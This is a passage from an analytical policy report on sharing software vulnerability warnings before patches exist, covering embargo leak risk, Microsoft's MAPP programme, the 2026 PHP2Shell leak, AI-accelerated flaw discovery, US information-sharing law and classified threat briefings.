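Leaks aren't really independent, either. If all 150 recipients read the notice on one platform, the security of that platform may matter more than the number of readers. A security firm can't keep a flaw secret, however careful its staff are, if its country requires it to report flaws to the government. Operators can also reveal a flaw just by following the advice. If 5,000 utilities disconnect the same model of pump controller on one afternoon, anyone who regularly scans the internet will see those controllers disappear and know which product to examine.

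### When a head start is worth it

Early notice pays if the head start averts more harm than the probability of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would do.

In the pump case, suppose 1,000 utilities own the controller and attackers have a chance r of finding the flaw by themselves during the embargo. Assume attackers who know the flaw are equally likely to hit any utility that is still connected. The benefit of early notice is r times the number of utilities that disconnect. The harm is the chance of a leak times the number still connected, times 1 − r, because a leak does no extra harm if attackers already know. The table shows how high r must be for the benefit to exceed the harm, again with p at 0.1%.

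| Who gets the early notice | Chance of a leak | Utilities that disconnect | Early notice pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 utilities, and half act | 14% | 75 | 63% |
| All 1,000, and half act | 63% | 500 | 39% |
| All 1,000, and 18% act | 63% | 180 | 74% |

The response rate matters a great deal, because warning operators through a channel they ignore adds the risk of a leak and protects hardly anyone. CISA's ransomware calls achieved a response rate of about half, while Li and colleagues got at most 18% from an email.

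Warning only 150 utilities makes a leak much less likely, but it does worse here than warning all of them because 925 would remain exposed if a leak happened. A short list makes more sense if it covers the utilities that would suffer most of the damage, such as those serving the largest cities. If attackers are already using the flaw, r is 100% and the coordinator should warn everyone.

### Microsoft's early-sharing programme

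A short list also works better if each member can protect many others. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security firms details of flaws in Microsoft products before the patches come out, so that the firms can update their own products to block attacks. Their customers get some protection without being told about the flaw. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports about 100 partners and up to five days' notice. The Wire China (2025) reports that most partners get 24 hours and a small vetted group gets up to two weeks.

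In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The timing cast suspicion on MAPP. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cites Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro as saying that Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reports that Microsoft itself found attacks as early as 7 July, the day before its first patch.

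A leak by a MAPP member is only a suspicion. Childs called it "the likeliest scenario" and noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, where about a dozen members were based, but that doesn't show that any member was involved. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* points out that a researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May. Word may have spread from there, or the attackers may have found the flaw themselves. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft blamed groups linked to China, and Beijing denied involvement. Microsoft investigated a possible MAPP leak but doesn't appear to have published the result.

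Microsoft changed the programme anyway. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that since August 2025, members in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China, no longer get proof-of-concept code, a working example of the attack. They get a general written description instead, and Windows Central reports that it arrives at the same time as the patch. These firms and their customers have therefore lost their head start.

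Sorting members by their country's law is reasonable, since a contract with Microsoft can't override that law, but it doesn't protect against a careless or dishonest member elsewhere. Microsoft says it reviews members continuously, and in 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPtech, for disclosing proof-of-concept code. But Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that there hadn't been much investigation of which partners behaved responsibly. Microsoft could give each partner slightly different code so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. It may already do this, since it keeps some of its precautions confidential.

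### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In 2026 researchers using AI found two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run code on a web server. The PHP project publishes only source code, and most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which need time to package a fix. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the project also warned firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could protect sites that didn't patch straight away. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted large cloud hosts.

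Close to 100 vendors knew about php2shell during the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers. The table combines the Foundation's timeline, from Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), with Dan Lorenc's account of Chainguard's part, from Barnes's *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) is the source for the attack attempt.

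| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, reports a working attack |
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw with an AI model that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start circulating online, and the project moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
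| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, which had received the patch early, publishes software containing it |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The project's new release time |

The first public leak was apparently an accident. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person who posted the news didn't know about any restriction, and a TLP label can only restrain people who see it.

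The post contained no technical details, but CERT-EU, which handles security for EU institutions, advised organisations that couldn't patch in time to consider taking their sites offline. Several European governments, schools and hospitals took theirs offline, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Websites taken offline over PHP risks* (2026). In Britain more than 30 government services went offline, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). A leak can therefore disrupt services even if nobody attacks.

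The Foundation knew of no working exploit when it released the patches. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm watchTowr saw attempted attacks the same day, none of which had yet succeeded. By 30 October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Some attacks did succeed, and the threat tracker OffSeq lists confirmed compromises that include Palo Alto Networks devices. There seems to be no reliable count of victims.

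In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The mild outcome can't settle that question, because successful precautions would have led to the same result. The danger also isn't over. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Cisco's Talos unit estimated about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

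Chainguard's early release is harder to defend than the forum post. Lorenc justifies it by saying that Chainguard had found the flaw with little effort, much was already public, and other firms had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that those firms had seen only probing. Amazon's observation suggests that Lorenc had reason to worry, but an attempt isn't a working exploit, and Barnes argues that someone is always probing. The release protected some users about six hours sooner, but anyone could download the fixed software, so attackers could study the fix during those hours while most PHP users had no patch to install.

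*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began. Lorenc says the usual disclosure guidelines gave Chainguard a similar right. If a hundred participants share an embargo, the most impatient one will end it unless they all agree beforehand what counts as an attack and who decides.

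### Secrecy buys less time than it did

Chainguard found the PHP flaw with only a hint that something was coming, its own tools, and what Lorenc calls a basic prompt to look for bad flaws in PHP. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research, says people everywhere started hunting once the rumour was public. For open-source software, naming the product may now give away almost as much as describing the flaw, which is a problem for Project Zero's trial policy of naming products early. By contrast, an attacker who heard that a pump controller had a flaw would still need its firmware.

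The PHP flaws also show how often different teams can find the same vulnerability. A PHP developer noticed signs of the main problem in 2024, but nobody found a way to exploit it and the team couldn't agree on a fix. In 2026, at least four teams found it in under ten weeks. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates OpenAI's report to the same day as Calif's and Wiz's to 13 days later, although Gibler puts OpenAI's discovery in the weeks after Calif's. But Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and Chainguard had a hint, so we can't treat this as a typical rate.

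Older estimates are much lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of the flaws behind a private collection of exploits within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) estimated 15% to 20% a year for a set of widely used software that included browsers. Even 20% a year, spread evenly, is only about 3% over a 45-day embargo. That is far below any of the thresholds in the pump example, so secrecy was usually the better choice at those rates.

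Bagnall guesses that people report perhaps a third of valid Samba bugs more than once, which is close to the lowest threshold, 39%. But that figure covers flaws found again by people who report them, not by attackers, and has no time limit. AI developers and CERT/CC could produce a better figure by publishing the share of embargoed flaws that a second finder reports within 45 days. This would still be only a guide to r, because attackers don't file reports.

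AI also shortens the time between a patch and an attack. After WordPress fixed a serious flaw in July 2026, two teams independently rebuilt the whole attack over the weekend, according to the security firm Securonix. Others used AI to compare the old and new code and published working exploits before most administrators had patched. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit within minutes.

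Even a short head start can help. On 28 April 2026 the company behind cPanel, software for managing web hosting, privately told hosting providers about a flaw that it had already patched. A working exploit became public about 27 hours later. The security site rfxn reports that the first defensive measures came within three hours of the private notice. It also found a timestamp suggesting that an attacker had been using the flaw for about four months. If the timestamp is genuine, the embargo hid the flaw from victims when an attacker already knew about it.

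A hosting company has staff on duty around the clock who can act on a warning. A water utility that has to wait for its contractor may need several days, so the coordinator would have to warn it earlier and accept a higher risk that details of the vulnerability leak.

### Should anyone keep all the unpatched flaws in one place?

Attackers can steal details of unpatched flaws from a coordinator's database even if no recipient leaks them. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws, such as the one Gold Eagle is building up in VINCE, is "a juicy target for adversaries". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced a smaller breach of this kind in 2015. An intruder had read its private bug database and used a stolen flaw against Firefox users.

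Splitting the store doesn't necessarily reduce the expected loss. Suppose one database holds 5,000 flaws and has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, for an expected annual loss of 100 flaws. Ten databases of 500, each with the same 2% chance, have the same expected loss. The chance of at least one break-in rises to 18%, but each break-in exposes only 500 flaws. Splitting is probably worthwhile if losing 5,000 flaws at once would be much worse than ten separate losses of 500. But ten small organisations may each have weaker security than one large one, and separate stores would make it harder to spot flaws in shared components.

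Holding each flaw for less time has no such drawback. At Anthropic's pace of about 21 reports a day, a store that kept every report for 90 days would hold about 1,900, while one that kept them for 45 days would hold about 950. The intruder at Mozilla could read reports of 53 severe flaws, but Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them. Gold Eagle could compare incoming reports, pass the details to the maker, and then delete its own copy of the attack code. It would still have an index of affected products, and the Chainguard episode suggests that even this would be worth stealing.

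Attackers might be tempted to steal from Anthropic as well as Gold Eagle. In November, Anthropic knew of up to 4,100 confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Attackers with good models could find many of these themselves, which makes a stolen list less useful, but it would still spare them the work of sorting real flaws from false ones.

### Telling people in stages

An early notice can also give the mitigation without describing the flaw. CERT-EU's advice to isolate websites contained nothing that would help an attacker who had already heard the rumour. More precise instructions can reveal the flaw. The PHP advisory suggested switching off a particular upload setting, and an attacker could learn from that which part of the code to read. That was fine on release day but would have been risky a week earlier.

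A water utility could get a notice to block remote access to all its controllers until Friday, without being told which controller model has the flaw. This hides the flaw well, but utilities that don't own that model would lose remote access for no benefit, and many would stop complying after two or three such notices.

The PHP project told people in stages, first the developers who could write the fix and then the companies that could distribute it or block attacks. The published accounts don't mention any hospitals or utilities among those told early. A coordinator handling the pump controller case could add one stage for operators.

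| When | Who | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | The maker and the supplier of the password check | Everything, including how to reproduce the attack |
| About a week before release | Security firms whose equipment protects water plants | Enough to block the malformed login |
| Two or three days before release | Utilities that own the controller and can act in time | Which connection to block, and that local control will keep working |
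| On release | Everyone | The full advisory and the patch |

The third stage is worth adding only if the coordinator knows which utilities own the controller and expects many of them to act. If it would have to notify thousands of utilities to reach a few hundred owners, it should probably skip that stage and have the public notice ready to publish as soon as the patch is released. The coordinator should publish the mitigation at once if attacks start or the flaw leaks. It should do the same if the maker has gone out of business, since there will be no patch.

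## Does fear of legal trouble stop companies from sharing?

Companies have three legal reasons to keep quiet about a flaw. The product's maker might sue them or a regulator might punish them for sharing it. Competitors who coordinate their response might break antitrust law. And a company that knew about a flaw and didn't fix it will find it harder to defend itself in court if attackers use it.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies fairly well against lawsuits over sharing and against antitrust claims. It offers very little protection to a company that receives a warning and fails to act. Congress has let the Act lapse twice since September 2025, and it is due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

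### Is a flaw a "cyber threat indicator"?

The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines indicators to include whatever is needed to describe a security vulnerability or a way of exploiting one, so they aren't limited to evidence of an attack, such as the internet address of a hacker's server. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Industrial controllers count as information systems.

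The faulty password check in the pump controller therefore qualifies as a cyber threat indicator. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives almost the same example, a researcher who shares a technique for getting into an industrial control system without authorisation. The guidance doesn't have the force of law. The firewall rule that blocks the malformed login is a defensive measure. A flaw found by an AI model still qualifies, because the definition doesn't depend on who found it.

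It is less clear whether the Act covers large batches of AI findings. It covers only what is "necessary to describe or identify" a flaw, and the two departments warn that the full contents of a hard drive may go beyond that. A complete copy of the controller's firmware might too. Unchecked findings may also fall outside the Act, because a suspected flaw that turns out to be harmless was never a vulnerability. An AI developer is more likely to be covered if it checks its findings before sharing them.

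Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says one could argue that the existing definitions already cover much of what AI requires. He would still add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. The definitions don't need that update to cover flaws in ordinary software.

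### Lawsuits over sharing

Manufacturers sometimes sue companies that disclose flaws in their products. In 2016 the security firm MedSec gave its findings about St Jude Medical's heart devices to an investment firm, which bet against St Jude's shares and published the findings. St Jude sued both firms for defamation. US regulators later confirmed that some of its equipment was vulnerable.

The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the Act's rules. Its purpose in sharing must be to protect systems, which MedSec would have struggled to show. It must also remove personal information that it knows is irrelevant to the threat, and guard the indicator against theft.

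The U.S. Code's definition of "private entity" includes local governments that supply water, gas or electricity, so a town's water department gets the same immunity as a private utility. A county hospital probably doesn't, because the definition includes local governments only when they provide utility services.

The Act may also give Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels some legal force. The labels aren't binding in themselves, but the Act's 2015 text requires recipients to obey lawful restrictions that the sharer places on an indicator. An ISAC member who ignored an AMBER label and posted the flaw online would probably lose the Act's protection for that post.

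The Act doesn't override contracts, so it wouldn't have released Project Glasswing's partners from the confidentiality terms that Anthropic loosened in May. It also doesn't excuse illegal methods of finding a flaw. The government may use shared indicators to prosecute computer fraud, so a researcher who tested an attack on a working water plant without permission could be reporting their own crime.

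### Sending a flaw to the right federal office

Private organisations can share with one another by any route and keep their immunity from lawsuits. To keep it when they share with the federal government, they usually have to go through the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. They can use an automated feed, a form on a CISA website, an email to CISA, or a CISA programme that uses these methods. According to guidance from the Homeland Security and Justice departments, an organisation that reports a flaw to another agency doesn't get immunity, even if that agency immediately forwards the report to Homeland Security.

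The Act makes two exceptions. A company may tell its own federal regulator about a threat, and it may discuss an indicator with any agency once it has shared that indicator properly.

These rules matter for Gold Eagle because the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together. A utility that uses a CISA form should be covered, but one that emails a Treasury official may not be. In September, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley, advised companies to consider whether the Act protects them when they take part, and suggested that contract terms might provide any protection it doesn't. Those terms could do so only in part, because a contract between a utility and the government can't stop the pump company from suing.

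The president could settle the question by designating the Treasury as a second official entry point, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The U.S. Code rules out the Defense Department and the National Security Agency for that role. For now, it is safest for a utility to send the flaw to CISA first and talk to the Treasury's engineers afterwards.

### Antitrust, public records and regulators

Suppose three competing controller companies bought the same faulty password check and want to publish their advisories on the same day. A lawyer could worry that agreeing on what to tell customers, and when, would break antitrust law. Under the Act, private entities don't break antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange indicators or help one another prevent or reduce a threat.

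The antitrust risk was small even before the Act. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Justice Department had taken much the same view in 2000. But the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing or the exchange of customer lists, so the three companies shouldn't pool their lists to work out which utilities to warn. After taking legal advice, they could each give their own list to a coordinator instead.

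The protection from public-records requests is probably more useful to a town's water department, which normally has to release many documents to anyone who asks. Without an exemption, an attacker could request the department's correspondence about unpatched equipment. The Act exempts indicators from federal, state and local disclosure laws. A company that shares a flaw with the federal government also keeps any trade-secret protection it had.

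Governments may not use an indicator that a company shares with them under the Act to regulate its lawful activities, including through enforcement action, but they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. Because the clause covers only "lawful" activities, a power company that admits breaking a patching standard may get no protection. The clause also doesn't bind the grid's regulator, NERC, because NERC isn't a government body.

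The table applies the Act to two ways of sharing the pump controller's flaw before a patch exists.

| Legal risk | An AI company sends the flaw to WaterISAC | A town's water utility reports it to Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over sharing | Covered by any route, unless a contract forbids sharing | Covered if the report goes to CISA by an approved route |
| An antitrust claim | Covered | Hardly arises |
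| A public-records request | A town utility that gets the notice doesn't have to release it | Covered at every level of government |
| Action by a regulator | The limits apply once a government has the information | The report can't be used against lawful activity |
| Blame for not fixing the flaw | Utilities that get the notice aren't covered | Not covered |

If WaterISAC forwards the flaw, that is a separate act of sharing, with the same legal protection if the centre follows the rules. But the Act doesn't set out who should be told first, and its protection doesn't make it wise for the AI company to tell WaterISAC before telling the maker.

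### Blame for a flaw the operator knew about

Suppose WaterISAC warns a utility in March about an open connection, the utility does nothing, and in June an attacker uses it to stop the pumps. Residents sue for negligence. The Act bars lawsuits over receiving the warning, but the residents are suing because the utility left the connection open.

The Act does say that it creates no "duty to warn or act" when someone receives an indicator. The residents therefore can't base their case on the Act, but they may not need to, because ordinary negligence law may already require the utility to take reasonable care. The notice would help them show that the utility knew about the danger. The exemption from public-records laws doesn't appear to stop a court from ordering the utility to produce the notice as evidence. (A town's utility may have other defences under state law, which the Act leaves intact.)

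In March 2017 US-CERT alerted Equifax, a credit-reporting company, to a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used on its websites. Equifax's security team ordered a patch, but nobody installed it on one vulnerable system. Hackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission, another federal agency and the states. The 2015 Act was in force throughout but didn't shield Equifax, because the case was about its failure to protect the data.

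Avoiding notices wouldn't protect an operator much, though. Once the advisory is public, a court can ask whether the operator should have known about it. An early notice from an ISAC only means the operator loses the excuse of ignorance a few days sooner.

The fear makes more sense when companies search for flaws themselves. A utility that scans its systems with an AI model and gets 150 possible flaws has a record of when it learned of them, even though it hasn't had time to check most of them. Before the utility runs the scan, a lawyer might reasonably ask whether it has the staff to deal with the results. AI developers hold much longer lists, but the Act creates no duty to share them either, so nobody could use the Act to sue Anthropic over the confirmed flaws it hadn't yet reported in November.

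Congress could bar courts from treating a notice about a flaw as proof of negligence if the operator took the recommended mitigation within a set time. This rule would work better than giving operators immunity for flaws they knew about, which would remove one of the few financial reasons to fix them. Ohio has had a comparable rule for data breaches since 2018, which gives businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some lawsuits.

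A utility can already help its legal position by recording why it delayed a patch. A record showing that the notice arrived on Monday, staff blocked the connection on Tuesday, and the patch is due at the spring shutdown would be good evidence of reasonable care.

### The SolarWinds case

Many security officers drew the opposite lesson about written records from the SolarWinds case. In 2020 the company discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network-management software. Three years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations in which employees had described weaknesses.

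In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about SolarWinds' statements after the attack. The judge let the SEC pursue claims about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

Shane Barney, the former federal security chief, wants stronger protection for companies that report flaws to Gold Eagle. In an interview with GovCIO Media & Research, he cited SolarWinds as an example of the risks companies face in deciding whether to share sensitive information. But the SEC claims that survived in court concerned the difference between what SolarWinds told the public and what its staff knew. The SEC didn't sue the company for sharing a flaw, so immunity for sharing wouldn't have helped Brown.

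The case did show that a frank memo can become evidence against its author. Security officers who respond by writing less down may find it harder to get a flaw fixed and to prove later that they tried.

### Two lapses and another deadline

The Act originally ran for ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of both lapses, citing CISA's guidance.

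| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | Extended |
| Until 11 December 2026 | Extended again by a stopgap funding bill |

During a lapse, companies can still share flaws, but the Act doesn't protect any new sharing. Because the extensions are short, an AI developer that signs a two-year agreement with an ISAC can't know whether the Act will still cover its sharing a month later.

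Most of the people involved want a long renewal of the information sharing law. The House homeland security committee voted unanimously last year for a version that would run until 2035. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a straightforward extension.

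The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He won't support one unless Congress also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the earlier conduct of the agency CISA, which has the same initials as the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. Peters has two renewal bills, one of which would rename the Act and restore protection for the period in 2025 when the Act had lapsed.

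On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law into the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. They included groups for aviation, telecommunications and technology. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also lists groups for banks and utilities. The House's version of the defence bill contains the renewal and the Senate's doesn't, so negotiators have to decide whether to include it.

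As of 23 November, the deadline was still 11 December, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a longer renewal since. If it passes another stopgap instead, the dispute will continue in the new Congress in January. Peters is retiring, and Paul may no longer chair the committee.

### Did companies share less without the Act?

Little evidence supports the business groups' claim to Congress that the speed at which defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty" the Act provides.

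Daniel told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing since the long-term authority ended. His account is more convincing than an opponent's would be because he wants Congress to renew the Act. *America's AI cyber defense gap needs Congress to act*, which he wrote with Spencer Michaels and Janet Egan, had argued that repeated lapses undermine certainty. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, which an alliance of existing members could easily miss.

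The lapses in legal protection are weak evidence of whether fear of lawsuits stops companies from sharing. The 2025 lapse lasted six weeks and coincided with a government shutdown, so if companies sent less to CISA, it may have been because they feared lawsuits or because nobody at CISA was there to respond. The 2026 lapse lasted only a few days. Companies might also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection soon.

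Members can share with an ISAC whether or not the government is open, so each ISAC could use its own files to compare the number of reports it received per week before, during and after the 2025 lapse. It could also count how many members asked their lawyers before reporting. Nobody seems to have published such figures.

There is better evidence that legal protection alone doesn't make organisations share. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme lets them exchange threat indicators directly between computers. Its protections include immunity from lawsuits and the option of remaining anonymous to other participants. Yet in September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that use had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Participants shared about 93% fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020, although the legal protections were in force throughout.

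CISA attributed the fall mainly to a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving data into the system. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants who would supply information. Neither cause has much to do with lawsuits. But a federal agency's decision to share doesn't depend on a law that protects private companies, so the 93% figure can't show how much that law matters to those companies. The programme also mostly carries information such as suspicious internet addresses, and companies may feel differently about sharing an unpatched flaw in their own equipment.

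The Government Accountability Office was more positive, finding in July 2025 that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to the sharing of threat information between the government and others. This is compatible with the inspector general's findings, because a law can help even while one programme that depends on it declines.

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) draws partly on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Several of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and one of GAO's 16 policy options is to improve the sharing of threat information. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a major reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools voluntarily. The experts should know their own organisations' legal concerns, but GAO was asking about the use of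 AI in cybersecurity generally. A company that hesitates to describe how someone misused its model may still be willing to report a flaw in a pump controller.

Money may be a bigger obstacle than law. When Daniel described what had got worse over the past year, he said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST had decided to analyse only some flaws. He blamed both on cuts to federal staff and budgets, which a ten-year renewal of the Act wouldn't reverse.

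### The end of closed meetings

Companies seem to have reacted more strongly to losing the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2025 than to the lapse of the 2015 Act. Industry representatives said that some sensitive discussions had stopped after the council ended, while Daniel didn't see a similar change when the Act lapsed. However, the representatives wanted the council back, so they had a reason to stress the damage.

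The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies advise federal agencies in private. It was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires groups of outsiders who advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their records. Without the exemption, officials who invite a dozen water companies to agree on advice about which plants to protect first may have to let anyone attend.

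The 2015 Act doesn't fill this gap, because it covers indicators and defensive measures, and a discussion of which plants matter most is neither. A company can still report a flaw privately to CISA, and CISA can still phone a utility. But they lost a private setting where several companies and officials could plan together, for example to decide who should get an early notice.

To restore those discussions, the council's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, will need a similar exemption, and companies will need to believe that the next homeland security secretary won't abolish it.

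## Does government secrecy keep warnings from operators?

Government secrecy keeps some warnings from operators, mostly those about who is attacking and how. It is a smaller obstacle for AI-found flaws, because an AI developer that finds one doesn't need permission to tell the product's maker. Secrecy matters more when an intelligence agency finds a flaw itself, or learns from a secret source that attackers know about one.

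### Why a security clearance may not help

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts a foreign hacking group's messages and learns that the group plans to use the flaw in the pump controller. If every water utility got a warning, the group might realise that someone was reading its messages. The NSA therefore classifies its report, so only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it.

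Probably nobody at a small water utility has a security clearance. CISA can sponsor employees of infrastructure companies for clearances, but the government doesn't appear to publish how many hold them. Getting a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2024.

Even an employee with a clearance may not be able to do much with what they learn in a classified briefing. They can't tell the contractor who maintains the controllers what to look for, or explain to the plant manager why the remote connection must be removed this week. Someone with enough authority could order the change without giving a reason, but at most utilities that person probably isn't the one who attends the briefing.

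For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), auditors asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside organisations what made it hard to share information about cyber threats.

| Challenge | Organisations that named it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 13 |
| Classified or sensitive material that few people may see | 13 |
| Information that arrives late | 10 |
| Too few organisations volunteering what they know | 9 |
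| Information that recipients can't act on | 9 |
| Weak ties between the organisations | 8 |

Nine of the 13 organisations that named classified or sensitive information as a problem were federal agencies, so the complaint comes at least as much from the government as from the people it is supposed to warn. Transportation officials told GAO that when other agencies give classified briefings on certain threats, only operators with cleared staff can attend. The count covers more than classified information, though, because "sensitive" includes unclassified material that agencies restrict for other reasons. Just as many organisations named money as a problem.

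One outside organisation said the FBI briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. Secrecy may have caused the delay, but so may an open investigation or a slow office.

Federal agencies have trouble sharing classified information even with one another, and a rural hospital is less likely to receive it. CyberScoop reports that officials at the Commerce, Justice and Defense Departments told inspectors general that they couldn't use some classified threat information to protect unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer it. Justice Department officials also said they lacked the facility clearance needed to receive some of it.

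### Extracts, one-day clearances and CRISP

The simplest remedy is to write an unclassified version. Intelligence reports sometimes include a "tear line", below which the author repeats the useful part without revealing the source. For the pump controller, that part could be one sentence telling utilities to block the remote connection.

In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. It described the group's methods in enough detail for operators to search their own systems for signs of it. But the hackers had been inside some organisations for at least five years, so those organisations got the advice late, whether because of secrecy or because nobody had noticed the break-ins.

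According to GAO, CISA and other agencies have also planned to make it easier to declassify the harmless parts of threat indicators held on secret systems. There don't seem to be any public figures on how many of these parts reach operators or how long each takes to clear.

A second remedy is to give people security clearances for a day. In 2013 the FBI did this for scores of bank employees and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a secret video briefing on attacks that had knocked bank websites offline, Reuters reported at the time. Such briefings can persuade executives to spend money on a threat. They are a poor way to deliver a notice about a flaw, because the executives who attend can't pass the details to the engineers who have to act on them.

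The electricity industry has a better arrangement. Under the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), a participating utility puts a device at the edge of its network that copies information about passing traffic and sends it to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre. Analysts there compare this information with classified intelligence on foreign hackers. If they find a match, the utility gets an unclassified alert through E-ISAC. Staff at the utility don't need clearances because the classified information stays at the laboratory.

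The utilities in CRISP serve about three-quarters of American electricity customers. Many small utilities are outside it, which is why E-ISAC's chief executive asked Congress for money to expand CRISP. There is no public evidence of how many break-ins the alerts have stopped.

CRISP looks for attacks, so it can't warn a utility about a flaw that nobody has used yet, but the same idea might work for flaws. Utilities could give a cleared team a list of their equipment, and the team could tell the owners of a particular controller to block remote access by Friday without explaining why. The team would have to guard those lists, since they would help an attacker choose targets. Utilities would also have to trust advice that came without a reason.

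### How the US decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government sometimes wants to keep a flaw secret so that it can use it. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), agencies weigh their competing interests, or "equities", and decide whether to tell the maker about a new flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military hacking. The government created the VEP in 2010 and acknowledged it in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. Intelligence officials denied the report.

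The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the current rules. The review board includes the NSA, the CIA and the Justice and Defense Departments, which have uses for unpatched flaws. It also includes Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce, whose main interest is usually getting flaws fixed. The NSA provides the secretariat. Makers, operators and the public have no seat on the board.

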